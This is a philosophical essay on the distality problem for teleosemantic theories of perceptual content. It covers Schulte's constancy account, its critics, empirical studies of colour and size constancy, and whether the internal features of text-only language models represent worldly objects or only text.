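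Garson objects that Schulte gives the same argument for constancy that Dretske gave for the general case, and no argument for restricting the claim to constancy mechanisms. In his analogy, one person argues that knowledge requires true belief, because nobody can know what is false or what they do not believe. Another gives the same reasons for saying that knowledge requires *justified* true belief. We have no reason to accept the stricter theory until its defender argues for the additional requirement.

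In his 2022 reply, Schulte rejects Garson's criticisms. Garson had anticipated one defence of the restriction, that Schulte is explaining only sensory perception and not states that several senses share. Garson replies that a more general theory is better, other things being equal. For example, an account that explains both biological functions and the functions of artifacts is preferable to one that explains only biological functions, because it reveals what the two kinds of function have in common.

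But other things are not equal here, because a many-to-one mapping is too weak by itself. In Dretske's device for learner drivers, many pointer positions produce the same tone, but this gives no reason to think that the tone represents the car's speed. With size constancy, different images can produce the same state, but the same image can also produce different states, depending on distance cues. An image 2 degrees high comes from an object 1 cm tall at 29 cm, which may be a worm, but from an object about 0.6 mm tall at just under 2 cm, which a toad with size constancy should ignore. The toad's state therefore follows the object's size, whereas if it worked like Dretske's device, it would follow a range of image sizes. Schulte could give this as a reason for requiring constancy in particular.

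It is also doubtful that Dretske's theory is more general than Schulte's. To keep a state from representing the disjunction of proximal stimuli, Dretske had to add that the animal can learn new signs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to rule out representations that innate sensory systems produce. Schulte's theory applies to a toad whose size constancy is innate, and Dretske's does not. But Dretske's theory applies to a rat whose snake detector draws on several senses, and Schulte needs another explanation of why that state is about snakes.

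### Is the naturalness condition ad hoc?

Garson agrees with Schulte that the content should not be a disjunction of stimuli. But he objects that Schulte adds the naturalness condition only because his theory would otherwise give the wrong result, without deriving it from a deeper principle about content. Garson thinks Dretske needs no such addition.

Schulte could answer that we already prefer natural causes when we describe what something responds to, even if it represents nothing. A smoke alarm responds to smoke. We could instead list every source and say that it responds to smoke from toast or smoke from candles or smoke from curtains, and so on, but nobody would think this was an equally good description. Schulte's theory explains content by what a system has the function to respond to, so it is not surprising if the same preference applies to content.

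Garson may need a similar preference. The learning argument rules out any fixed list of stimuli as the content of the rat's state, but not a general description that covers both the signs of a snake that the rat responds to from birth and those it learns. Garson needs a reason to say that the state represents a snake rather than a stimulus that fits such a description.

The comparison with the smoke alarm makes the naturalness condition look less ad hoc, but it does not show that the condition always favours the distal object. The alarm also responds to particles inside its casing, and "particles inside the casing" is no more disjunctive than "smoke in the room". If the proximal stimuli that cause a constant perceptual state share a simple enough relational property, Schulte needs an argument that the distal property is more natural than the shared one.

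### Is potassium too far out?

Price calls the error of placing the content too far away the "far-out" version of the distality problem, and Schulte introduces the immediacy condition to solve it. Garson finds the condition plausible in itself but denies that the insect example involves the distality problem. The toad's state is about the insect whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium, so the only question is which property it represents the insect as having. Garson therefore treats the example as a case of the "vertical" problem, like the question of whether a toad represents a worm as food or as something small and elongated.

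If Garson is right, Schulte's account is little affected, since he could keep the immediacy condition as an answer to the vertical problem and rely on constancy and naturalness for distality. But the example fits both the vertical problem and the distality problem. Redness and potassium are properties of the same insect, yet the insect takes in potassium before it changes colour, so they also belong to different stages of the causal chain. Roche and Sober use such a difference in stage to distinguish the distality problem from the disjunction problem.

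In other examples, the cause that is too far out is a separate object. Suppose a creature has evolved to approach when it hears a doorbell, because visitors bring food. The visitor makes the bell ring, and the bell makes the creature's eardrum move. On Neander's condition, responding to the bell is a means of responding to the visitor, so the creature's auditory state represents the visitor. The immediacy condition would select the bell instead, assuming constancy and naturalness have excluded the eardrum. Because the visitor and the bell are different things, this is not a dispute about which property the creature attributes to one object. Garson's criticism therefore applies at most to Schulte's example, not to every case the immediacy condition addresses.

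### Does constancy make a state a representation?

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives constancy a larger role. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he claims that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient" for perceptual representation. He is explaining what makes a sensory state a representation at all, whereas the distality problem concerns what a representation is about.

Schulte connects the two questions. In *Perceptual representations* (2015), he responds to Burge's charge that theories based on biological function count too many states as representations. He combines some of Burge's ideas with a theory of the same general kind as Neander's, and doubts that Burge's own view is coherent without an appeal to function.

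Burge thinks that all sensory states have the function of indicating something. But he denies that this is enough for representation, because a state can perform its function without being accurate. For example, a quick but inaccurate sense may help an animal more than a slow and accurate one.

The light from a square table, seen from one side, could also have come from a table of another shape. As we walk around it, the changing images could have come from a table that was changing shape. Burge thinks that our visual system settles on a square table by following "formation principles", automatic processes that favour the causes that are likely in our usual environment, where few tables change shape. These processes lead to mistakes in unusual conditions. Burge concludes that constancy mechanisms separate distant things from their effects on the perceiver, and that this is why perceptions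 can be accurate or inaccurate.

Adams and Maher draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancy is not sufficient for representation. They compare perception with shivering, which has the function of indicating that a mammal's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can also go wrong, as when an animal shivers at a normal temperature. Burge does not count such responses as representations, because they indicate the state of the animal's own body and not something in its surroundings. Adams and Maher see no reason why this difference should matter. Burge compares the distinction between distal and proximal causes to that between reality and appearance, but they reply that a retinal image is just as real as a table. The image could be an appearance only if it represented the table as being some way, and Burge agrees that retinal images do not represent anything.

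They also doubt that variation in the stimulus is what secures distal content. A sphere has the same outline from every direction, and it would be odd if we could represent cubes but not spheres. They admit this example is not decisive, and it seems weak. The image of a sphere still changes size with distance, and Burge requires only that a constancy mechanism produce the state, not that every object engage the mechanism.

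None of this counts against Schulte's explanation of why a perception is about one link in the chain and not another. Adams and Maher accept that constancy mechanisms have the function of indicating distal things, and deny only that this makes their products representations. But shivering does raise a question for Schulte, because it also has a chain of causes, with nerve signals between the drop in temperature and the shivering. If shivering has the function of indicating the drop and not the nerve signals, something other than perceptual constancy may explain why. Schulte could reply that his theory does not apply to shivering because shivering is not perception.

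Adams and Maher's other objection starts from the fact that constancy is usually incomplete. *Perceptual Constancy* made this point about shadows and telephone poles, and *On Perceptual Constancy* maintains that people usually lack full constancy for both spatial properties and colour. Adams and Maher therefore reject Schulte's claim, in his 2012 summary, that frogs respond to the real size of objects and not to the size of retinal stimuli. They say that size constancy mechanisms respond to real size only some of the time, and that at other times the size of the retinal image affects the response.

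For Schulte's argument, imperfect constancy may only make the content less precise. If the toad's cells respond to slightly smaller objects when they are close than when they are far away, the toad may represent a range of sizes, but these are still sizes of objects. Adams and Maher draw a different conclusion. They hold that a system represents something in its own right, and not just because we interpret it that way, only if it can change its behaviour to correct at least some of its mistakes. A person who thinks that he should shut his mouth can shut it, but a window that we say should be shut cannot do anything about being open. Constancy mechanisms cannot correct their own failures of constancy, so Adams and Maher deny that these mechanisms represent anything by themselves.

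They allow that a constancy mechanism may be part of a larger system that does represent things. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators. There is some evidence, which other researchers have questioned, that adults punish infants for incorrect calls and reward correct ones. If adults do this, the monkeys' visual experiences might be representations because the troop can correct its members.

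A single animal might also meet the condition. Suppose the kangaroo rat learns to respond to the smell of a lizard as if it were the smell of a snake, and stops after repeatedly finding no snake. It has changed its behaviour in response to a mistake, but it discovers that there is no snake only because the usual sights and sounds do not follow the smell. We can describe its mistake as taking the smell for a sign of snakes or as taking it for a sign of those sights and sounds. So even if representation requires the ability to correct mistakes, this ability does not determine whether the rat's state is about the snake or about the stimuli.

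## Do actual constancy mechanisms respond to a common proximal cause after all?

Schulte's argument from constancy depends on the premise that no single type of proximal stimulus is common to all normal occasions, but he defends this premise without describing any particular mechanism. Balthazar examines mechanisms that vision scientists have proposed for colour constancy. He argues that these mechanisms keep an experience constant by responding to something constant in the light.

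### One product, two unknowns

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface (its illumination) and what proportion of that light it sends back (its reflectance). White paper has a reflectance close to 1, and coal has one close to 0. If nothing such as fog or tinted glass is in the way, then

luminance = illumination × reflectance,

where luminance is the intensity of the light that arrives from the surface. The eye receives only the product. A luminance of 3 might come from a white surface of reflectance 1 under an illumination of 3, or from a middle-grey surface of reflectance 0.5 under an illumination of 6. Psychologists call this an inverse projection problem, because the visual system has to work backwards from the stimulus to the scene, and more than one scene fits. The earlier example of objects 1 cm and 2 cm tall is an inverse projection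 problem too.

In Balthazar's example, two surfaces side by side fill the whole field of view. Surface A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and surface B is middle grey, with a reflectance of 0.5.

| Occasion | Illumination of A | Illumination of B | Luminance of A | Luminance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Dim light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Unequal light | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

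If a creature's experience depended only on luminance, A would look in dim light much as B looked in daylight, because the luminance is 3 in both cases. Suppose instead that the creature's visual system treats the region with the highest luminance as white and sets the lightness of every other region by the ratio of its luminance to the highest. B's luminance is half of A's in both daylight and dim light, so the creature sees A as white and B as middle grey each time, although every luminance has changed.

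Vision scientists proposed this rule early on, and *Human color constancy based on the geometry of color distributions* describes finding the brightest surface as perhaps the simplest way to estimate the illumination. The rule works only if light falls evenly on the scene and something white is in view. In the unequal light, B has the higher luminance, so it looks white. A, which is white, looks light grey, as if its reflectance were 3/4.5, or about 0.67.

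### What stays the same in the light

The mechanism keeps A looking white by responding to a relation within the light, namely that A's region has the highest luminance. Balthazar calls such a relation a surrogate for the surface's colour. The surrogate is proximal because it is a property of the light that reaches the eye, not of the surface.

Suppose that the creature's ancestors lived in all kinds of light, and that natural selection favoured this mechanism because it helped them recognise white things. Whenever a white surface caused the experience of white, the light from that surface was also the brightest in view. Its luminance varied, but the surrogate, being the brightest in view, was present each time. The surrogate is therefore a normal cause of the experience, just as whiteness is, and the visual system has the function of responding to both. In the unequal light, B produces the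 experience because it has the highest luminance, even though it is not white, while the white surface A fails to produce it because its luminance is lower.

Balthazar's example of a species whose ancestors met only one proximal stimulus raised a similar difficulty, but only because of the species' unusual history. The surrogate raises the difficulty for a species whose ancestors met many stimuli. Schulte's naturalness condition also excludes the surrogate less easily than it excludes the proximal disjunction, because "the brightest region in view" is not a list of stimuli.

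Balthazar concludes that Schulte's theory leaves it indeterminate whether the experience represents the surface or the light. The problem may be worse, because when two candidates are equally natural, Schulte's immediacy condition favours the nearer cause, which here is the light. The theory would then imply that the creature sees a relation between luminances and never a white surface. To avoid this, Schulte needs to show that whiteness is more natural than that relation, not just equally natural.

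### Naturalness and the chemistry of colour

Someone might say that whiteness is more natural than being the brightest region, because whiteness seems to be a property a surface has by itself, whereas being the brightest region is a relation to other regions. Balthazar replies that Schulte links naturalness to not being disjunctive, and it is hard to see how the surrogate is disjunctive. He adds that some relations are highly natural, and quotes the philosopher Maya Eddon, who treats distances in space and time as the standard examples.

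His main reply is that the surface's property is relational too. When light strikes a solid object, it usually enters a layer, often only micrometres deep, where electrons absorb some of it. The rest leaves the object and travels to the eye. An electron can absorb a photon, a particle of light, only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant higher one. Visible photons have energies of about 1.77 to 3.1 electronvolts (eV).

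Balthazar imagines an object with vacant levels 2.2 eV and 3.0 eV above the occupied one. Under white light, it absorbs light with energies around 2.2 and 3.0 eV and reflects the rest, which gives the object its colour. What an electron absorbs depends on the gap between its level and a vacant one, not on its energy alone. An electron with 2 eV absorbs visible light if there is a vacant level 2 eV higher, but not if the only vacant level is 4 eV higher. So the cause of the object's colour is a relation between energies, and so is the surrogate, which relates the energies of light from different regions. Balthazar thinks it very implausible that either relation is more natural than the other.

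Schulte might answer that the relevant property is reflectance, the surface's disposition to reflect a certain proportion of the light at each wavelength. Philosophers typically regard this disposition as intrinsic, meaning that an object has it regardless of its relations to other things. Balthazar replies that very different physical arrangements can produce the same reflectance. It may depend on the energy levels of electrons, on the vibration of bonded atoms, or on structures about as large as a wavelength of light that make light waves interfere. Similarly, one object may be fragile because its atoms are irregularly bonded, and another because the forces between its molecules are weak. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis argue that a property with such varied bases is relatively unnatural, though Jerry Fodor disagrees. Balthazar concludes that reflectance has no clear advantage over the surrogate.

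This last argument also counts against the surrogate. Many mixtures of wavelengths can have the same luminance, and any illumination and reflectance with the right product will produce it. If varied bases make reflectance unnatural, they should also make "the region with the highest luminance" unnatural. But that only makes the two equally natural again, and Schulte needs reflectance to be more natural than the surrogate.

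His position is stronger for size, which was his own example. An object's height is a distance between two points, and distances are the standard examples of natural relations. For the earlier creature that recognises objects 1 cm tall, the surrogate combines a fact about the light with a fact about the creature's eye muscles, so it seems a much less natural property than height. Balthazar restricts his argument to colour, and his chemistry does not apply to height.

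### How complete is human constancy?

Human vision is far more complicated than the creature's, but Balthazar thinks his argument would apply equally to a more realistic mechanism. He points out that some well-known models of colour constancy also estimate surface colours from a summary of the light, such as its average over the scene. More recent models use all the information in the responses of the light-sensitive cells.

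Experimenters usually measure colour constancy with an index. An observer scores 0 if her matches follow the light that reaches her eye and 1, or 100 percent, if they follow the reflectance of the surface. She scores above 1 if she overcompensates for the illumination.

Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, asked 16 people to bring familiar objects whose colours they remembered well. The 17 objects included a green scarf and a red candle. After the experimenters took the objects away, participants chose from 1,600 coloured chips the one that best matched each object from memory. They did this in ordinary office rooms, once in daylight and again on other days with coloured filters on the windows. The mean constancy index was 93.9 percent and the median was 99.2 percent. Under the filters, participants chose the same chip as in daylight about half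 the time, and the same chip or an immediate neighbour 90 percent of the time. By chance, they would have chosen the same chip less than once in a thousand attempts. The remaining errors were about as large as one would expect from the limits of memory.

Earlier experiments had measured constancy at anywhere from about 15 to 80 percent, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the task. Many of those experiments showed flat patches on a computer screen under two simulated lights at once. Instructions also mattered, since constancy was low when participants had to make two patches appear the same and higher when they had to make them look as if cut from the same paper. People may therefore be able to attend to either the light or the surface, and choosing a chip from memory might measure their judgement about the object as well as their experience of it.

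For shades of grey, as in Balthazar's example, *The Reality of a Head-Mounted Display (HMD) Environment Tested via Lightness Perception* reports a constancy index of 75 to 85 percent in a virtual-reality headset, compared with averages of 80 percent for real objects and 65 percent for flat screens. These results are a problem for the simple rule about the brightest region, which predicts perfect constancy whenever the light falls evenly and something white is in view.

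The degree of constancy cannot settle the dispute between Schulte and Balthazar, because a mechanism with a perfect surrogate would produce perfect constancy. Schulte needs evidence that people do not rely on the same surrogate each time.

### Removing one cue at a time

Rodríguez, Hedjar and colleagues (2024), in *Color constancy mechanisms in virtual reality environments*, tested three possible surrogates by making each one useless in turn. Ten people explored a virtual office and ten others a virtual forest. They first saw a grey toy lizard in neutral light. The experimenters then changed the light to blue, yellow, red or green and asked participants to pick the matching lizard from five. One sent the same light to the eye as the original had, one had the original's reflectance, and the others fell between these two or beyond the reflectance match. With all the cues available, constancy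 was high.

The three cues were the colour of the lizard's immediate surroundings, the colour of the brightest region, and the average colour of the scene. To make the brightest region useless as a cue, the experimenters added a bright object that stayed neutral in colour whatever the light. This caused only a very small, statistically insignificant drop in constancy. When they instead put each lizard on a leaf that always looked the same shade of pink, constancy fell significantly in every coloured light, most of all in green.

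Rodríguez and colleagues kept the average colour of the scene neutral in two ways. Adding new objects with opposing colours had only a small effect on colour constancy, but changing the reflectances of the objects already there almost abolished it. Both changes were designed to cancel the same cue, so people's choices cannot have depended simply on the average. The researchers conclude that colour constancy relies on interpreting the scene, not on calculations over individual points of the image.

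This evidence makes it doubtful that people depend on one simple surrogate. It does not directly refute the rule in Balthazar's example, because the experimenters changed the colour of the light, while Balthazar changed its brightness. It also does not show that perception is free of surrogates. When the experimenters changed the reflectances of the other objects, people tended to choose the wrong lizard even though the right one was still there, much as Balthazar's creature sees a grey surface as white.

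A rule based on the brightest region of the whole scene should go wrong in shadows where the light is a different colour. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* compares scenes lit by both sun and sky, in which the shadows receive only skylight, with scenes lit by skylight alone. Averaged over four colours of skylight, the index was 1.16 in the scenes with shadows and 1.08 in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only three observers, the experiment could easily have missed a real one. Still, all three compensated well for the colour of the light in the shadows.

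Balthazar could say that the surrogate is the brightest region within each separately lit area. But then the visual system must also work out which areas are separately lit, perhaps from the shapes and blurred edges of shadows, and the surrogate must include whatever cues it uses. If several cues can replace one another, the surrogate becomes a complicated function of all of them. Such a function always exists, because an experience that depends on the input must depend on some feature of it. Its existence therefore doesn't settle whether it is as natural a candidate for the content of the experience as the reflectance of the surface.

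The more recent models that Balthazar mentions suggest that constancy mechanisms may not respond to a common proximal cause. These models combine the information in the light with assumptions about which surfaces and illuminations are common. If human vision works this way, the simplest description of what the stimuli for white have in common may be that a white surface is their most probable cause. That description mentions the surface. An objector could give a long formula about light instead, but it would be much less natural than "white".

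This defence works only for perceivers that use many cues. A creature that relied on the brightest region alone would still represent a relation in the light, despite having some colour constancy. Schulte could accept this result, but he would then have to add that a constancy mechanism gives rise to distal content only if it is sufficiently complicated. It would also matter how simple the toad's mechanism is.

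### Toads that can move

*Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises experiments that Ewert and his colleagues began in the early 1960s. In one, a square circled a toad that was free to move, while electrodes recorded from nerve cells in its visual system. The researchers varied the square's size and its distance from the toad. Cells in the retina responded according to the square's visual angle, but cells in the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain that contains the T5(2) cells, responded according to its real size.

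The results support Schulte's description of the toad, with some qualifications. The square was not shaped like a worm, and Ewert says the constancy holds only "within limits". In earlier experiments on awake toads immobilised with drugs, the responses of cells in the tectum also varied with visual angle. The drugs presumably removed signals that the toad needs to judge distance. Ewert lists three such signals that do not require both eyes: the apparent shift of objects as the animal moves, triangulation, and the focusing of the lens. An immobilised toad cannot move its head, and it may not be able to focus.

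The cells therefore cannot be responding to the size of the retinal image alone. If the toad's size constancy has a surrogate, it combines the image with one or more signals about distance. Ewert's summary does not report whether each of these signals is enough without the others. If each is, no single combination of image and signal need be present on every normal occasion, and the case for real size as the content is stronger. If the toad always relies on the same signal, there is a fixed surrogate, as in the example of the creature that recognises height. Schulte would then need the argument that height is more natural than a mixture of visual angle and bodily signal. Removing the signals one at a time, as Rodríguez and colleagues did for colour, would help to decide between these possibilities.

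Some animals have information about distance without using it to judge size. The praying mantis *Sphodromantis viridis* can detect small differences in the distance of its prey, but it chooses prey by visual angle. On Schulte's theory, whatever state in the mantis registers the size of its prey does not represent real size. Midwife toads judge prey mainly by visual angle about two weeks after metamorphosis, and by real size about six months later. The later ability does not necessarily depend on learning. Even if natural selection gave both stages the same visual system, it is not obvious when the toad's perception begins to represent real size.

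### Gibson's invariants

The idea that the light contains something constant predates the dispute about Schulte's theory. The American psychologist James Gibson held that perception consists in picking up "invariants", relations in the light around an observer that stay the same while other things change. According to Mace, Gibson thought that no images, representations or memories come between the perceiver and the world, because the information is already in the light. The ratio between the luminances of A and B is a simple invariant, since it stays at two to one when the light dims evenly.

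Gibson thought that such invariants explain how we can perceive the world directly, whereas Balthazar treats them as things we might perceive instead of the world. Gibson's conclusion depends on the claim that an invariant specifies something in the surroundings, meaning that a law connects the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, criticised his theory and defended the more usual view that perception involves inference.

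Turvey, Shaw and colleagues reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept Gibson's claim that affordances could be seen directly if the light lawfully specified them. Affordances are what surroundings allow an animal to do, such as stand on a firm surface. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think that the laws Gibson needed exist. The unequal light in Balthazar's example shows how hard it is to find such laws, because the region with the highest luminance need not come from a white surface. Gibson's followers can look for a better invariant in the light that reaches a moving observer. Favela and his co-author argue that the problem of illusion disappears once we consider how an animal's perception and action work together. For example, somebody who could walk up to surfaces A and B might notice that a separate lamp was shining on B.

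But even a perfect law linking an invariant in the light to a surface property would not solve the distality problem. If an invariant occurred when and only when a white surface was in view, an experience that varied with the surface would also vary with the invariant. There would be no illusions to show that the creature was responding to the light, and the surface and the invariant would both still be normal causes of its experience.

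The view that perception involves inference seems to do better, since someone who infers from the light that a surface is white has drawn a conclusion about the surface. But an inference leads from one state with content to another, so a theory that aims to explain content by causes cannot take inferences for granted. Nor can it take for granted the "assumptions" that vision scientists attribute to constancy mechanisms, such as the assumption that the brightest region comes from a white surface. Balthazar uses the word figuratively. If a mechanism literally assumed something about surfaces, it would already represent distal things, and we would not need constancy to explain how.

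## Does a model that reads only text have more than one route to the world?

The toad and the one-eared listener each receive light or sound from a nearby object. A text-only language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained on text, with no image, sound or sensor input, so anything it represents about the world must reach it through people's words.

Software first divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, revises these numbers layer by layer based on the other tokens, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's numerical weights so that it predicts the next token better, often using trillions of words of text. In post-training, they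 adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers and people's rankings of alternative answers.

A feature is a pattern of activation inside a language model that researchers identify by what makes it active. Suppose a model has a feature, E, that is active whenever the text is about the Eiffel Tower. Someone sees the tower and writes about it, software divides the text into tokens, and the tokens activate E. The causal chain is often longer, because the writer has only read what other people wrote. The distality problem is to explain why E should represent the tower rather than a later link in the chain.

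Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls the obstacle "text-boundedness". He illustrates it with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually replies in place of one of them. Its replies are convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller think a text-only model is in the same position.

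Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the obstacle can be overcome. They hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and if selection or learning has given it the function of doing so. They think that some states of text-only models meet both conditions. In a footnote they set aside worries about exactly which content a state has, because they regard such worries as misguided if theories of content are scientific theories. But they can't so easily set aside the choice between the tower and text about the tower, because they conclude that the states are about something outside language.

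### Four candidates

Dretske's argument from constancy suggests that we can compare the candidates by varying the text that activates E and seeing which ones stay the same. He did not apply the argument to language models.

| What E might represent | Different wording | Different language | Different author | False text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token string, such as "The Eiffel Tower is closed today" | Changes | Changes | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |
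| The disjunction of all strings that activate E | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The topic, as people write about it | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The tower | Same | Same | Same | Same tower, but not as described |

Two people can type the same string, and it can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, but rewording it produces a different string. If the original string accounts for one in every thousand activations of E, its probability given E is 1/1000, so E does not carry the information that the string occurred.

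The other three remain candidates after every change. The disjunction of strings raises the same difficulty as the disjunction of retinal images. The topic is harder to rule out as a rival to the tower, because it is a single condition that all the strings meet rather than a list. It resembles the surrogate property in Balthazar's example, being the brightest region in view.

One reason to prefer the topic to the object is that a text can have a topic that doesn't exist. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) includes fictional characters, along with cities and scientific entities, among the things that language models answer questions about. A feature that is active on text about Sherlock Holmes would presumably work in the same way as E, but there is no Holmes for it to represent. A single account of both features would therefore have to use the topic, since only one of them has an object.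 This is not decisive, because a person's thoughts about Holmes and about the tower may also involve the same kind of brain process, and her thoughts about the tower are still about the tower.

One reason to prefer the tower as what E represents is that the strings are hard to characterize without mentioning it. They were all written by people writing about the Eiffel Tower. This description is not circular, since a theory of what models represent may take the content of the writers' thoughts for granted. Without mentioning the tower, one has to describe the strings by their statistics, such as which words tend to occur near which others. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, concludes that the features of pre-trained models represent statistics of this kind. But if the statistical description that fits E is long and arbitrary, the tower is a much more natural candidate.

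### When the text is false

The table leaves out a difference between E and a perception. A worm is sometimes in front of the toad and sometimes not, so the toad's state can carry the information that one is there. But the Eiffel Tower exists whether or not E is active, so on Dretske's definition E cannot carry the information that the tower exists to anyone who already knows that it does.

A more useful example is a condition that varies, such as whether the tower is closed to visitors. Suppose a feature C is active exactly when a writer claims that the tower is closed, and 10% of these claims are false or fictional. Given C, the probability that somebody has made the claim is 1, while the probability that the tower is closed is 0.9. On Dretske's definition, C therefore carries information about the text and not about the tower. Misleading stimuli caused the same problem for the creature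 that detects height. In that case the better candidate for the content was a disjunction, but the better candidate for C is the single, fairly natural condition that somebody has made the claim.

Williams considers a reviewer's suggestion that a model's states might correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with the presence of coconuts near the person using it. Williams replies that people often use words when the things they refer to are not nearby, because they talk about absent, past, possible and fictional things. This is a good reason to deny that a feature indicates a coconut near the writer, but a weaker reason to deny that it indicates anything about coconuts, since people can write accurately about coconuts that are far away.

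The comparison changes if C also responds to indirect evidence. Suppose that of every 100 activations of C, 80 follow a claim that the tower is closed, of which 8 are false. The other 20 follow reports that all the tower's staff are on strike, with no mention of closure, and the tower is closed on each of these occasions. Then

Pr(somebody claims that it is closed | C) = 0.80, and
Pr(it is closed | C) = 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92.

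The tower is now a better candidate for what C represents than the claim is. An objector can propose a broader condition, that the text gives a reader reason to think the tower is closed, and this condition has a probability of 1. But the more kinds of evidence C responds to, the less the texts have in common apart from what they are evidence for. The case for the tower therefore depends on how many kinds of evidence C responds to, much as the case for representing a surface's colour depended on how many cues a perceiver could use.

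### One channel and many witnesses

Whatever the wording, the tower can affect E only through a token sequence. Dretske denied that voltmeters have beliefs because a voltage can affect the pointer in only one way, and a critic could deny that a text-only model has beliefs for the same reason. His example about Elmer supports this criticism, because a state carries information about any link that all the routes to it share. On every route from the tower to E, somebody decides to put something into words, so E carries the information that somebody has done so.

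The comparison with the voltmeter is not quite fair. A given voltage always produces the same current in the instrument, whereas people can describe the tower in indefinitely many ways. The model is more like the one-eared listener, whose single channel also carries great variety and who still hears trumpets. Her case shows that distal content is possible with a single channel, but not that the variety within the channel makes it possible. However, the sound of a trumpet depends on the trumpet more closely than writing depends on the tower. Apart from recordings and imitations, there is no trumpet sound unless a trumpet is playing, but people can write that the tower is closed whether or not it is.

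Coelho Mollo and Millière compare models with people who rely on testimony. Most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium, not the books or broadcasts that told them of it. They see language models as a further link in the same chain. In a later post on The Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they acknowledge that models differ substantially from biological cases because they depend completely on human go-betweens. Somebody who reads about uranium has handled other metals and can connect what she reads with them, but a text-only model has no source more direct than text for anything it represents.

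The uranium example has a further limit. Someone who learns of Elmer's death from a single letter, and never hears of it again, has a belief about Elmer, not about the letter. Her belief has only one route, so a variety of routes can't be what makes it about Elmer. The same goes for beliefs about uranium. Testimony gives us good reason to think that thoughts can be about their indirect causes, but that reason has little to do with constancy.

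The number of independent writers supports an argument closer to Dretske's. Suppose each writer has a 5 percent chance of describing the tower as iron when it is not. If three writers have each gone to look, the chance that all three make this mistake is 0.0125 percent (0.05³). If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 5 percent. Agreement among many writers who observed the tower separately is therefore much better evidence about the tower than any one text is.

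We can also trace texts back to their nearest shared cause, as with Lloyd's channels. Different people wrote the texts about the tower, in different languages and at different times. If these people saw the tower for themselves, the nearest shared cause of their texts is the tower. If they all relied on one encyclopedia, it is the encyclopedia. For texts about Sherlock Holmes, it is Conan Doyle's stories, which seems reasonable.

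This argument concerns how E was formed, not what activates it on a given occasion. When someone types a sentence about the tower, E responds to that one sentence, and the sentence's chain of causes may not include any other witness. The many witnesses matter only if a feature's content depends on its training history, as Dretske thought a belief's content depends on learning. Even if it does, tracing the training texts back to the tower does not explain why a feature should represent their nearest shared cause rather than what the texts have in common.

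### Do a model's words refer?

Some philosophers approach the question through the model's output instead of its internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the strings a model receives have "natural histories", which may be enough to connect its words with the world. They draw on a tradition that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam began. On Kripke's account, somebody names a thing, other people pick up the name from her, and a later speaker can refer to the thing through this chain even if most of what he believes about it is wrong. If ants happened to trace the words "Eiffel Tower" in the sand, the marks would not refer to anything, because there would be no such chain.

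Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use the name the way the people he got it from used it. Millière and Buckner report several responses to the objection that models may have no intentions. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because its developers build it to continue the patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, since children and people who repeat a name mechanically can also pass on its reference.

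Reference of this kind needs only one unbroken chain, and variety in the wording adds nothing to it. So the fact that a model's words refer in this way does not show what E represents. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers the view that models are cultural technologies, like photocopiers and printing presses, whose output inherits its meaning from what people wrote. A photocopy of a letter about the Eiffel Tower is about the tower, but no part of the photocopier represents it. Similarly, "Eiffel Tower" in a model's output could refer to the tower even if E represented only a pattern in text.

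Lederman and Mahowald see a difficulty for this view in cases where a model seems to introduce a new name. Millière and Buckner describe a model that names the parts of a picture it has made from typed characters. The model cannot have inherited such a name's reference from its training text. If the name refers, some state of the model probably helps to explain why, and a theory of the model's output would then need a theory of its internal states. But the thing named is a string of characters the model has produced, so the example gives no reason to think the model's states are about towers.

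### What does training select for?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition concerns function, which Artiga and Sebastián also thought an informational theory needs. In pre-training, the developers' procedure changes the weights so as to reduce the average value of

−ln Pr(next token),

where the probability is the one that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This measures how well the model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that four out of five writers give the wrong year for the tower's opening, that only two years are in play, and that each is a single token. A model that gives the wrong year a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.50. A model that gives the right year a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 1.33, so pre-training favours the common mistake.

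If the toad's ancestors had received worm-shaped images without any worms, they would have starved, and selection would not have favoured their visual system. But if the same texts had somehow existed without a tower, pre-training from the same starting point would have produced the same network, because in pre-training both the stimulus and the measure of success are text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. The model's proximate function is to predict the next token. But there are far more ways to describe a state of the world than there are states of the world, so a model that keeps track of the state can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises descriptions. They conclude that pre-training can select for states that represent the world, at least in limited domains. Their main example is a network that was trained only on records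 of moves in the board game Othello and developed internal states that correspond to the position on the board.

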